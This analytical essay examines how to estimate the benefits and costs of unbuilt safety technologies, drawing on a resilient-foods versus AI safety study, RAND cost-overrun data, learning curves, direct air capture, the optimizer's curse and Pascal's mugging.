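A technology's chance of working depends on what is left to do, while its level records only what engineers have already shown, so a high level doesn't imply a high probability. Two devices that have worked in a laboratory can both be at level 4, even if one needs only ordinary manufacturing and the other needs a material that nobody knows how to make in bulk. The levels are also ranks, so level 6 doesn't mean twice the chance of level 3, and level 4 out of 9 doesn't mean 44%. The steps between stages can be uneven, as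 they are for cell and gene therapies, which have a 10.8% chance of approval from Phase 1, 16.0% from Phase 2 and 44.1% from Phase 3. Reaching Phase 2 adds about five percentage points, and reaching Phase 3 adds another 28.

The level also depends on the job. DART's method, for example, is much more mature for small asteroids than for the largest ones.

To turn a readiness level into a probability, we would need to know how many of the past projects at that level succeeded, how long they took and how much they cost. Those projects would be our reference class, and the readiness level would help us choose them.

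### The resilient-foods study

In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) used expert judgement and multiplication to compare AI safety research with research on foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Smoke from a full-scale nuclear war could block the sun for five to ten years, and by one estimate about 90% of the survivors would then starve. Companies already make some of these foods, but the ability to expand production fast enough to feed the world does not yet exist.

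The study takes a longtermist view, measuring benefit as a share of humanity's long-term potential. It uses two versions of the same model. Many of the inputs to the first come from a survey by the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), an organisation that researches such foods. ALLFED asked 32 researchers who study global catastrophes, and eight replied. Two of the eight were co-authors of the study, and four were affiliated with ALLFED. Anders Sandberg, another co-author, supplied the inputs for the second version.

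| | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of planning and research | $26–190 million | $10–100 million |
| Years for which the work stays useful | 5–50 | 30–150 |
| Share of humanity's potential lost in a full-scale nuclear war | 1–90% | 5–10% |
| Share of that loss the work would prevent | 3–90% | 10–50% |
| Confidence that the 100-millionth dollar does more good on foods than on AI safety | 84% | 93% |
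| The same for the next dollar | 98% | 99% |

The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The survey asked what share of the loss would be prevented by spending about $100 million on planning, research and development. The average answer was 30%, and Sandberg's average was 20%. Both figures depend on whether the research succeeds, whether governments act on it, whether factories can switch over in time, and whether being fed would keep civilisation going, so they combine success probability and effectiveness. An answer of 30% could mean a 30% chance of solving the whole problem or near-certainty of solving a third of it. These have the same expected value but would call for different evidence.

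Denkenberger and colleagues calculated the confidence figures by drawing values at random from the ranges 32,000 times and counting how often spending on foods did more good. The 84% is therefore the share of simulated cases in which the 100-millionth dollar did more good when spent on foods, not the success rate of a tested forecasting method.

The difference between 84% and 98% comes largely from an assumption about diminishing returns. The study assumes that every doubling of total spending brings the same gain, so the value of a further dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. People had spent less than $1 million on preparing these foods for a catastrophe, so the next dollar looked extremely valuable. In the survey model, it was on average 400 times as cost-effective as a dollar for AI safety, while the 100-millionth dollar was only six times as cost-effective.

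### What the study assumed about AI safety

Both versions of the model use the same estimate for AI safety. It can be approximately reconstructed from the averages in the paper:

- Doubling all the safety work that would otherwise happen averts 3% of the bad outcomes from AI.
- By the time dangerous systems exist, 500 people are working on safety. Doubling the work therefore takes another 500, who each avert 0.006% on average.
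- The first person added achieves about 1.4 times the average, because of diminishing returns.
- One extra researcher today eventually means 2.3 extra researchers, as others follow.
- A research career costs $6 million.

The share of AI risk that a dollar removes is then

0.03 ÷ 500 × 1.4 × 2.3 ÷ 6,000,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹

At that rate, $1 million removes about one part in 31,000 of the risk. Based on the study's averages, the risk is roughly 5% of humanity's potential, so each dollar saves somewhat less than 2 × 10⁻¹² of that potential. The paper's range is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 1 × 10⁻¹¹, a factor of 500.

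Some of these inputs favor AI safety. Denkenberger and colleagues point out that the recruits who follow would need salaries too. If the same funder pays them, the result drops to 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. The assumed cost of a career, however, makes AI safety look less cost-effective. The study adapted an earlier model from the Oxford Prioritisation Project, which, according to a comment under *Quant model for AI safety donations*, had used $1.8 million, less than a third of the study's figure. The commenter called such values "fake numbers" that were still good enough for comparing orders of magnitude.

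The 3% figure matters most, and there was hardly any evidence for it. It is the average of a range from 0.1% to 10%, and no experiment or historical case supports either end. The study gives the range a long upper tail, so the median is only 1%, but the less likely high values raise the average to 3%.

The question about doubling the work comes from an online calculator by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, then researchers at Oxford. *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, the post that introduced it, invites readers to enter their own guesses. It calls the method crude and says the answer should be right "within a few orders of magnitude". One reader of the post replied that the calculator had only moved the confusion from the value of a career to the effect of doubling the field. The author found the smaller question easier to have an intuition about. That is a fair reason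 to split up the problem, but the estimate still rests on intuition rather than measurement.

A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* observed that 500 people seem to have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 people would have. This is a reasonable argument for assuming diminishing returns in the estimate, but we can't tell from it whether doubling the work removes 0.1% of the risk or 10%.

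Denkenberger and colleagues did not test how wrong the 3% would have to be to change their results, because they had taken the AI model from earlier work. If we accept the published ratio of six for the 100-millionth dollar in the survey model, AI safety matches foods once doubling the work averts 18% of bad outcomes, which is above the assumed range but hardly absurd. With careers at $1.8 million, about 5% is enough. For the next dollar, no value of this one input can reverse the result, because a ratio of 400 would require doubling the work to avert more than 100% of bad outcomes. Someone who rejects that result has to dispute the figures for foods, or several inputs at once.

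These are the study's assumptions from 2022, when it put spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year. The size of the effect is still a guess. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a 2026 post by a university student, uses 5% per doubling, based on a forum comment, and notes that nobody has measured the effect. Charles Jones's model of AI safety spending requires a similar input.

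### What the reviewers said

The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, commissioned three reviews of the preprint *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. The reviews appear alongside the preprint with the authors' reply. Taylor (2023) summarised the ratings in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. Alex Bates, who works on cost-effectiveness analysis, gave the study 40 out of 100. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist and a friend of Sandberg's, gave it 65, and Anca Hanea, a specialist in expert judgement, gave it 80.

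Bates thought the study should have compared foods with doing nothing. Because its main result is a ratio, a mediocre case for foods can look excellent next to a poor case for AI safety. The authors replied that they chose AI safety because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk. They wanted to attract money to foods, not take it from AI safety. A funder still needs to know whether the foods are worth their cost.

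Bates also objected to the survey, which had only eight respondents, some of them with an interest in the result. He suggested rerunning the model without the answers from the authors and ALLFED's affiliates, and publishing all eight answers. He described Sandberg's model as another survey with a single respondent, and suspected that Sandberg had known the first survey's results. The authors said they had not shown Sandberg the other model's inputs. Even so, the two models share their structure and their entire AI side, so their agreement is no evidence that those parts are right.

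Denkenberger and colleagues had called their result robust because reversing it took three to five inputs at the pessimistic ends of their ranges. Bates answered that the ranges could be wrong. A single input might belong far below its pessimistic end, and the test wouldn't reveal this. Hanea noted that the study hadn't tested other model structures. Janzwood worried that a policymaker who sees "84% confidence" may assume it comes from past trials, and suggested giving readers outside the field a verbal description such as "high confidence".

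Some of the disagreement was about what research money buys. Bates read the study as saying that an invention costs about $86 million. On that reading, the early dollars achieve nothing and the last one delivers the whole benefit, so a calculation that values the first dollar most gets the order backwards. The authors replied that the money pays for several separate activities, and that cheap early research can raise the chance of success by showing which foods deserve more work. This seems right for planning and for choosing between foods, but it's less convincing for a factory process that has to work at full scale before it feeds anyone.

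Bates criticized the cost estimate most sharply. He called it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent about 40% of the damage from a nuclear war, particularly as the estimate left out raw materials and assumed that supply chains would survive. The authors replied that it covered only work done before a disaster, but agreed that it was probably too low. They said they had since raised it but gave no new figure. In the survey model, the average dollar spent on the work was originally 20 times as cost-effective as spending on AI safety. A tenfold increase in the cost would reduce that to about twice as cost-effective.

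## Estimating what the technology will cost

Denkenberger and colleagues raised their estimate of what resilient foods would cost, and cost estimates for things nobody has built usually rise. The $2 billion estimate for the hypothetical device may rise too.

### Why first estimates are low

An estimator can only price what is on the drawings. Before a working version exists, the drawings leave out parts that the device will need, so the estimate omits their cost. The estimator can add an allowance for surprises but has to guess its size.

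*Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) describes why early cost estimates for new kinds of industrial plant tend to be too low. RAND, an American research organisation, produced the study for the US Department of Energy, which wanted to know why the estimated cost of making fuel from coal and shale kept rising. Estimators who had no site yet priced the plant for "Anytown, U.S.A.", and building on a real site routinely cost more. New processes also ran into unforeseen problems, so the design kept changing after the estimate. These changes nearly always raised the cost, as when a plant needed an extra unit to remove impurities, a metal that resists corrosion, or storage to keep it running during breakdowns.

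Incentives also make estimates too low. Plant owners told the RAND team that they distrusted estimates from the people who had developed a process, because the developers were trying to sell it and had seldom built a plant. Optimism has the most effect while a design is vague, because the estimator can assume a cheap pump until the drawings specify one. Some managers also sent estimates back as "too high". The estimators then cut the allowance for surprises, and the new figures were usually even further below the final cost.

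### The RAND study of first-of-a-kind plants

To measure the error, Merrow and colleagues collected data from 34 firms on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in the United States and Canada. The cost analysis covered 106 estimates for 40 of these plants. The researchers converted the figures to constant dollars and removed the effects of unexpected inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and owners' decisions to make a different product or a different amount. They also excluded estimates that managers had ordered staff to reduce, so the results leave out that source of error.

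| Stage of the project | Estimates | Accuracy the industry expected | Average estimate as a share of final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7 | ±40% | 49% |
| Before the project is fully defined | 18 | ±30% | 62% |
| End of project definition | 30 | ±20% | 78% |
| Engineering at least 30% complete | 27 | ±10% | 83% |
| Engineering nearly complete | 24 | ±5% | 93% |

The earliest estimates averaged about half of the final cost. There were only seven of them, and they varied widely, with one standard deviation either side of the average running from 27% to 72%. Doubling an early estimate would therefore correct the typical error but could still leave a funder far from the final cost. Outside events of every kind, including the inflation and regulation that firms tended to blame, explained only about a quarter of the total shortfall.

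Most of the remaining error was predictable. Estimates were less accurate when more of the cost was for technology with no commercial record, when impurities had caused trouble in development, when the plant had more linked steps, and when the firm had done little engineering or site-specific work. An equation based on these features and on how many items the estimate covered accounted for 83% of the variation.

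One example is a six-step plant with no site and no engineering, whose estimate covers one of three items that the equation counts, such as land. If the technology is all in commercial use and impurities are no problem, the equation predicts that the estimate will be 77% of the final cost. If the process is still in research, unproven technology makes up 60% of the cost, and impurities cause moderate trouble, the equation predicts 34%, so the plant would cost about three times the estimate.

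Merrow and colleagues warn that the same coefficients may not hold for other plants. The sample includes only plants that were built and that firms chose to submit. It leaves out projects that owners abandoned when the estimate rose sharply, which may make the record look better than it was.

Chemical plants are also an odd basis for estimating the cost of a safety technology. But an earlier RAND review, *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), found that poor project definition, later changes and novelty were the main sources of error in cost estimates for every type of system it examined, including weapons and large public works. That is a fair reason to expect the same sources of error in estimates for a device or a factory. It is a weaker reason to expect them for a research programme, which can stop when its budget runs out, although it may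 then have produced nothing useful.

### How costs fall with experience

Costs often fall once people have built the same thing many times. A common model of this, Wright's law, is

*C(n) = C(1) × n⁻ᵇ*

where *C(1)* is the cost of the first unit, *C(n)* is the cost of the *n*th, and *b* sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of the number of units cuts the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2⁻ᵇ, known as the learning rate.

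If *b* is 0.32, the learning rate is about 20%. A first unit that costs $100 million is then followed by a second at $80 million, a fourth at $64 million and a thousandth at about $11 million. With a learning rate of 10%, the thousandth costs $35 million. Buyers must also pay for the first 999 units, and even at the 20% rate, all thousand together cost about $16 billion.

Nobody can fit this curve before units exist. Until then, *C(1)* has to be estimated, and RAND found estimates of this kind to be low. If the first unit costs twice as much as expected, the predicted cost of every later unit doubles too. Building one unit provides a measurement of *C(1)* but not of *b*, because estimating a slope requires at least two points, and estimating it reliably requires many more.

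Forecasters can borrow a learning rate from another technology, but they then face the problem of choosing a reference class again. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a more systematic method. Experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much it has to be customized for each site, and the forecaster then uses the learning rates of technologies with similar ratings. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. That's encouraging, though people went on to build all three technologies in large numbers.

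Knowing a technology's learning rate isn't enough to forecast its cost. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that defensible models with the same rate gave substantially different projections. Part of the difference comes from whether the models assume that manufacturers in one country learn from units built in another. Gambhir (2021) adds that learning rates may change as a technology matures, and that scarce materials or physical limits on efficiency can stop costs from falling.

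Merrow and colleagues doubted that experience would cut construction costs much for synthetic fuel plants. They expected later plants to run better, but only if the designers waited to see how the first one performed, passed on what they learned and avoided adding untested features. A device built only once gets no benefit from the learning curve.

### Testing cost forecasts against outcomes

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested forecasts from experts and from learning-curve models. For six energy technologies, they compared the forecasts each method would have given in various past years with actual costs in 2019. Some of the models predicted cost from the number of units built, as Wright's law does, and others from the passage of time.

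The models' central forecasts were closer to the 2019 costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges contained those costs more often. Experts also tended to give narrower ranges for 2030 than the models did. This fits the finding of Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, that experts forecasting technology are often seriously overconfident.

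However, both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, so actual costs were lower than forecast. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market changes across the energy sector probably explain this. *Clean technology cost projections* likewise notes that many forecasts for solar panels and batteries have been too pessimistic.

This result is compatible with RAND's, though it points the other way, because the two studies measured different things. RAND compared paper designs with the first plants that firms built from them, while Meng and colleagues followed technologies that were already on sale. A device could easily cost twice its estimate when first built and half its forecast by the thousandth unit. The energy study also needed technologies with cost records up to 2019, which rules out any that never reached the market. CMCC's *Recent technology cost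 forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* notes that the study covered one period and technologies whose costs move together. Six such technologies provide less evidence than six unrelated ones would.

### Capturing carbon dioxide from the air

Direct air capture is a useful case because it has a well-known price target and a few working plants. Its machines pull carbon dioxide out of ordinary air so that operators can store it underground, and people can cite that prospect as a reason to cut emissions less.

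Opinions about the cost of direct air capture (DAC) differed from the start. Contrary Research recounts that the American Physical Society cast doubt on its cost-effectiveness in 2011, two years after the Swiss company Climeworks got its first funding. People now most often cite a cost of $100 a tonne. According to Carbon Pulse's *$100/t no magic number for DAC as real-world costs diverge sharply* (2026), a Dutch supplier of the technology warned in February that costs vary widely between projects and that the $100 figure depends heavily on assumptions about energy, location and financing.

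The costs reported so far are much higher than the target. New Consensus' *DAC critical cost target* reports that Climeworks has put its capture costs at around $600 a tonne. Live in the Future (2026), a website that compares air-capture companies, lists about $1,000 a tonne or more for both of Climeworks' Icelandic plants, Orca and Mammoth. Both figures are second-hand and unaudited. *Costs and potentials* (Fuss, Lunstrum and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of published studies with a range of $400 to $2,500 a tonne, and even the bottom of that range is four times the target.

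Part of the gap comes from what the estimates count. Fuss and colleagues note that many studies leave out compressing, transporting and storing the gas, as well as the owner's costs and supporting infrastructure. The range also refers to gross removal, which ignores any carbon dioxide emitted by running the machines. If capturing a tonne causes 0.2 tonnes of emissions, a gross cost of $500 per tonne becomes a net cost of $625. Mission Innovation's *Common LCATEA Methodology and Case Studies for Direct Air Capture* (2026) aims to get analysts to calculate such costs in the same way.

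Low output also raises the cost per tonne, because the plant spreads its fixed costs over fewer tonnes. Mammoth can capture up to 36,000 tonnes a year when complete, but S&P Global (2024) reported that it opened with 12 of its 72 collector containers. Live in the Future counts 383 credits issued for the plant, about 1% of one year's full capacity. Some of that shortfall is because the plant is unfinished, but the site also says that the filter materials wear out faster than projected. It cites a registry filing that puts full-scale operation in May 2029, five years after the opening.

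The biggest difference is that the low figures are for a mature industry. Fuss and colleagues report that costs could fall to between $100 and $600 a tonne once direct air capture removes a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Even the ambitious scenario in the Belfer Center's *Prospects for Direct Air Carbon Capture and Storage* doesn't reach that scale until shortly before 2060.

The eventual cost depends heavily on how much each doubling of capacity reduces it, a rate that nobody can yet measure well. Orca and Mammoth together have a design capacity of 40,000 tonnes a year, and reaching a billion tonnes a year would take between 14 and 15 doublings. If a tonne costs $1,000 today and each doubling cuts the cost by 5%, the cost falls to about $470. At 10% it falls to about $215, and at 15% to about $93. The $100 target may still be right for the 2050s, but anyone who uses it to budget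 for removal this decade will run out of money long before reaching the planned tonnage.

### When cost and success go wrong together

If the hypothetical device costs $4 billion instead of $2 billion, which is roughly the average error in RAND's earliest estimates, its ratio of expected benefit to cost falls from 5 to 2.5 and its break-even probability rises from 4% to 8%. The expected benefit still exceeds the cost. But if the device's chance of working is also 5% rather than 20%, the expected benefit is only $2.5 billion and the ratio is about 0.6.

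The risk that a technology will cost more than expected and the risk that it won't work are linked. An unproven step can raise the cost and also stop the device from working, and a promoter who is too hopeful about one is probably too hopeful about the other. In the RAND data, plants with more new steps had less accurate cost estimates and also produced less. In the second six months after start-up, plants with no new steps averaged 94% of their design output, while plants with at least one averaged 66%.

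Suppose the device is equally likely to have a 35% or a 5% chance of working, and equally likely to cost $2 billion or $6 billion. The averages are 20% and $4 billion. Only the combination of 5% and $6 billion fails the test, with a ratio of about 0.4. The probability of that combination is 25% if the errors in the two estimates are independent, and 50% if they always occur together.

The expected net benefit is $6 billion in both cases, because neither the average benefit nor the average cost changes. Correlation alone is therefore no reason for a funder who can afford many such bets to reject this one, but it matters more to a funder who can afford only one. Checking the two inputs separately is also misleading when they are correlated, because the device passes each check.

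A higher cost estimate isn't always a bad sign, since engineers may have added a part that makes the device more likely to work, but that helps only if the funder is willing to pay for it. If the budget is fixed at $2 billion and the device turns out to need $4 billion, the money will run out before the device is finished, so anyone who underestimated the cost will also have overestimated the probability of success.

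## Why the most attractive estimates tend to be too high

A funder who corrected every estimate for missing costs and overconfident engineers would still tend to be disappointed. Funders pick the project that looks best, and it may look best partly because its estimate is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero.

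### How choosing creates a bias

Suppose a funder is choosing between two devices that each have a true benefit-cost ratio of 5. Each estimate is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, so the funder sees a 7 or a 3 for each device and picks the higher. At least one device gets a 7 in three cases out of four, so the chosen estimate averages 6, which is 1 above the true ratio. If the errors are 4 instead of 2, the chosen estimate averages 7. Adding options also increases the overestimate. With three devices and errors of 2, the average is 6.5.

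In Smith and Winkler's example, three options are all worth nothing, and the estimates of their value have bell-shaped errors. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. (About two-thirds of bell-shaped errors are smaller than one standard deviation.) With thirty options, the average overestimate is about 2 standard deviations.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ more, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the overestimate falls to 0.54, and if they are three apart, to 0.07. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives these figures to replace the 0.22 and 0.00 produced by a faulty simulation, so the overestimate is larger and shrinks more slowly than they first reported.

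If thirty proposed devices all have a true ratio of 1 and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 3, the best-looking one will have an estimated ratio of about 7, on average. The invented device's ratio of 5 would then be unremarkable. A funder who has heard of only one device can face the same problem, since its inventors may have dropped 29 other sketches that looked worse.

Choosing the highest estimate also favours the options that people know least about. *The best cause will disappoint you*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, simulates a choice among 30 charities, half well studied and half speculative. The two groups are equally good on average, but the errors in the estimates for the speculative charities are four times as large. The charity with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and usually a well-studied one would have been better. A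 donor who ignored the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate overall.

An unbuilt technology that competes for money with an existing one is in much the same position as the speculative charities. But the simulation assumes that true effects are equally spread out in both groups. Unbuilt technologies may well vary more than proven ones, with many failures and a few enormous successes, in which case a high estimate is more likely to be accurate.

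### The correction

The remedy is to move each estimate part of the way back towards what such projects are usually worth. That starting belief is called the prior. Smith and Winkler's correction is

*corrected estimate = prior mean + weight × (estimate − prior mean)*

*weight = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)*

A variance is the square of a standard deviation. The prior variance measures how much the true values of projects differ, and the error variance measures how far estimates tend to be from those values.

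Suppose devices like the invented one have an average ratio of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and estimates of the ratio have a standard error of 3. The weight is then 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1. The corrected ratio is 1 + 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 1.4, so the correction removes most of the apparent benefit.

| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Standard deviation of the error | Weight | An estimate of 5 becomes |
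|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

The device still passes at 1.4, but with a prior mean of 1 it couldn't have failed, because the correction never moves an estimate past the prior mean. With a prior mean of 0.5, it narrowly fails. The correction can also change which project ranks first. A rival with a lower estimated ratio of 3, but an error of only 1, has a corrected ratio of 2, which beats the device's 1.4.

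In the charity simulation, the weights are 0.8 for the well-studied charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones. With the correction, the donor picked a well-studied charity 90% of the time and was right 75% of the time.

The formula assumes an unbiased estimate, so known biases must be removed first. If the device is likely to cost twice its estimate, like the early plant designs in the RAND study, its ratio is 2.5 before the formula's correction and 1.15 after it. It's also possible to correct twice for the same error. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, multiplies its estimates for deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence for their effect on incomes comes almost entirely from one experiment. *The best cause will disappoint you* warns that applying the full correction on top of this would correct for the same lucky result twice.

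This correction is hard to make outside a simulation, because nobody observes the true values or the errors separately. Companies that measure many outcomes can overcome this problem. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that such a correction reduced bias in real-world evaluations at the technology company Meta. A funder of asteroid defences has no comparable set of results. The essay adds that the curse is weaker when all the options share errors, and that estimates which have already survived a second round of checking need less correction. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) goes further, arguing that such corrections are often unrealistic and that expressing all uncertainty as precise probabilities is a mistake.

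### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, used the same mathematics to make a general criticism in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was answering donors who multiplied rough guesses together and gave to the charity with the highest result. Some of them told him that charities working against human extinction must be the best, because "any imaginable probability of success" would make them so.

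Karnofsky compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Few people would trust the first rating more. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, adjusted for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. The same method would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70.

Karnofsky also objects to the incentives created by taking estimates literally. If donors reward a high estimate whatever the evidence behind it, organisations do better by promising a great deal and disclosing little. Donors also have little reason to pay for an investigation that might show the option with the highest estimate to be worthless. Both problems seem worse for unbuilt technology, because its promoters have no results to disclose.

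People who use rough estimates often reply that they have already been cautious, for example by assuming a 75% chance of failure. Karnofsky answers that such a discount is arbitrary. The right one depends on how unreliable the estimate is and how far it lies from what projects usually achieve. Suppose actions have an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that an action is worth *X*, with a standard error that is also *X*. The corrected value is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1), so beyond a certain point, a more extravagant claim should move us less. A claim of 1 becomes 0.5, 10 becomes about 0.1, and a million becomes about one-millionth.

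Karnofsky doesn't think donors can usually do this calculation properly, and he prefers to present intuitions openly as intuitions. He concedes that trusting your gut can be an excuse for believing what you want. Toby Ord commented under the post that maximising expected value is still the right aim, provided people calculate it correctly. Dario Amodei, who worked out the formula for Karnofsky and now runs the AI company Anthropic, replied that the objection is practical. People can accept expected value as a goal and still find that writing down probabilities and payoffs doesn't help them reach it well.

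### The prior decides a great deal

The corrected figure depends heavily on the prior, which people can dispute. David Barry, another commenter, took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it belonged to a charity in the top 5%. A typical charity would then save a life for $260 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, and for $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000. These two figures are only starting points for the correction, and they already differ by a factor of 17.

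The shape of the prior matters as well as its spread. A bell curve has thin tails, so it makes extreme values almost impossible. With a mean and standard deviation of 1, it gives a true ratio above 10 a chance of less than one in a quintillion. But Newberry's estimate for the asteroid surveys, $31,600 per life saved, implies a ratio of about 450 at the US value of $14.2 million per life. His estimate may be far too favourable, but a prior that rules it out before anyone looks at the evidence is hard to defend. Ord similarly objected that a bell curve is the wrong shape for the tiny-probability cases that Karnofsky wanted to dismiss.

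Imagine instead that 99% of projects are worthless and 1% have a ratio of 100. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 10. A project gets an estimate of 100, with an error of 30. Under a bell-shaped prior with the same mean and standard deviation, the corrected ratio is about 11. Under the all-or-nothing prior it is about 72, because a worthless project would rarely get such a high estimate.

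An all-or-nothing prior can also lower an estimate more than a bell-curve prior does. If the estimate is 5 with an error of 3, the project is almost certainly worthless, so an apparently good result lowers its expected ratio from 1 to nearly 0. *Updating Toward the Signal* proves that, without restrictions on the distributions, any combination of prior mean, estimate and corrected value can occur.

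Safety technologies probably resemble the all-or-nothing case more than the bell curve, since most fail and a few may be worth many times their cost. The 1.4 for the invented device should therefore be taken no more literally than the 5. But a funder who claims to have no prior still has to make the correction because, as Karnofsky says, people always know something about how often actions live up to their promise. For drugs and industrial plants, there are records of this.

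### Pascal's mugging

The choice of prior matters most when a tiny chance of success is multiplied by an enormous benefit. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, claiming to have magical powers and promising to repay him in extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet's contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected return is 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet because he has committed himself to maximising expected value.

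The mugger chooses the reward after hearing Pascal's probability, so he can always offer enough. Pascal can keep refusing only if his probability falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows. Karnofsky's formula has that effect, but because it assumes a bell curve. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who claims no magic. He asks for a pint of beer, and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long future and to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

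Some philosophers accept that a minute chance of a large enough benefit can outweigh a certain good. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why this view is difficult to avoid. Someone who is about to die has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades, each of which looked good, the person dies that night with a ticket that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

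Anyone who refuses the final ticket must either reject a trade along the way that multiplies the benefit for a very slight extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. One way to justify stopping is to say that value has an upper limit, so that the worth of a further good depends on how close the total already is to that limit. Beckstead and Thomas object that what we ought to do could then depend on events in remote places and times that nobody can now affect. Wilkinson uses the example of ancient Egypt in *In defence of fanaticism*, and concludes that following expected value is the much more plausible option.

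Always following expected value has serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a theory which always accepts long shots conflicts with some very plausible principles of choice. Such a theory also ranks any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, above every certain finite benefit. Someone who followed it consistently would have to take seriously every story with a large enough reward, so a rough idea for a safety technology would compete for money with a mugger's promise of an enormous reward for handing over a wallet.

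The alternative is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. This justifies refusing the mugger, but nobody has a good reason for putting the threshold at one in a million rather than one in a billion. In the devil's trades, one very small step across the threshold would also turn a valuable ticket into a worthless one. Small risks can add up to a large one, too. A million independent dangers, each with a chance of one in two million, have a 39% chance of producing at least one disaster, yet a person with a threshold of one in a million would ignore them all. Whether a risk falls below the threshold also depends on the period chosen, because an impact with a chance of one in a million per century has a chance of only one in 100 million per year.

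Karnofsky has also proposed looking at a decision from several perspectives and limiting how much any one can count. A commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* points out that averaging the perspectives' estimates doesn't achieve this. If two perspectives give a project a ratio of 0.5 and a third gives it 1,000, the average is about 334, so the extreme estimate still determines the result. The limit has to apply to each perspective's influence on the decision, which means giving up strict maximisation of expected value.

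### Percentages and billionths

Most proposals to develop a safety technology don't depend on probabilities as small as the mugger's. The invented device has a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a disaster, and so does Shulman and Thornley's package by their cautious estimate. That is ten trillion times the probability Pascal gives the mugger, and people buy insurance against events that are no more likely. Such estimates may be wrong, and the optimizer's curse is a reason to expect them to be too high, but acting on them doesn't require a theory of minute probabilities.

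Estimates for AI safety research can look like either kind. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), written some years before its publication, assumes that the whole field has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, and estimates that a reduction of 0.01 percentage points costs between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. A single dollar then has between one chance in 18 billion and one in 12.5 trillion of preventing the catastrophe. The chance per dollar is tiny only because a dollar is a tiny part of the programme, just as one vote is a tiny part of an election. The estimate should be judged by whether the programme as a whole has a reasonable chance of making a difference.

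By contrast, a defence system that halved the current risk from extinction-size asteroids would have about one chance in 300 million of saving humanity this century. The case for building it relies on a vast number of future lives, so anyone who recommends it has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't justify paying Pascal's mugger.

In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) combines a typical estimate of risk reduction per dollar with an estimate of the future's size and gets 3 × 10³⁹ lives saved per dollar. Grilo doesn't believe the result, because preventing near-term extinction makes the worst futures less likely but may mostly lead to futures that are slightly better, not astronomically good. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that saving a person from death usually adds a good deal to their life expectancy, unless the danger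 is about to return. The same seems true of humanity, so the benefit depends on how long the danger will last, the question Thorstad raises.

### Harm from the technology itself

The formula for expected benefit has no term for harm the technology causes. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and a laboratory that develops vaccines against dangerous viruses has to handle them. Analysts often include a "pessimistic" scenario, but a commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* notes that it usually just has smaller benefits and leaves out the possibility that the project backfires.

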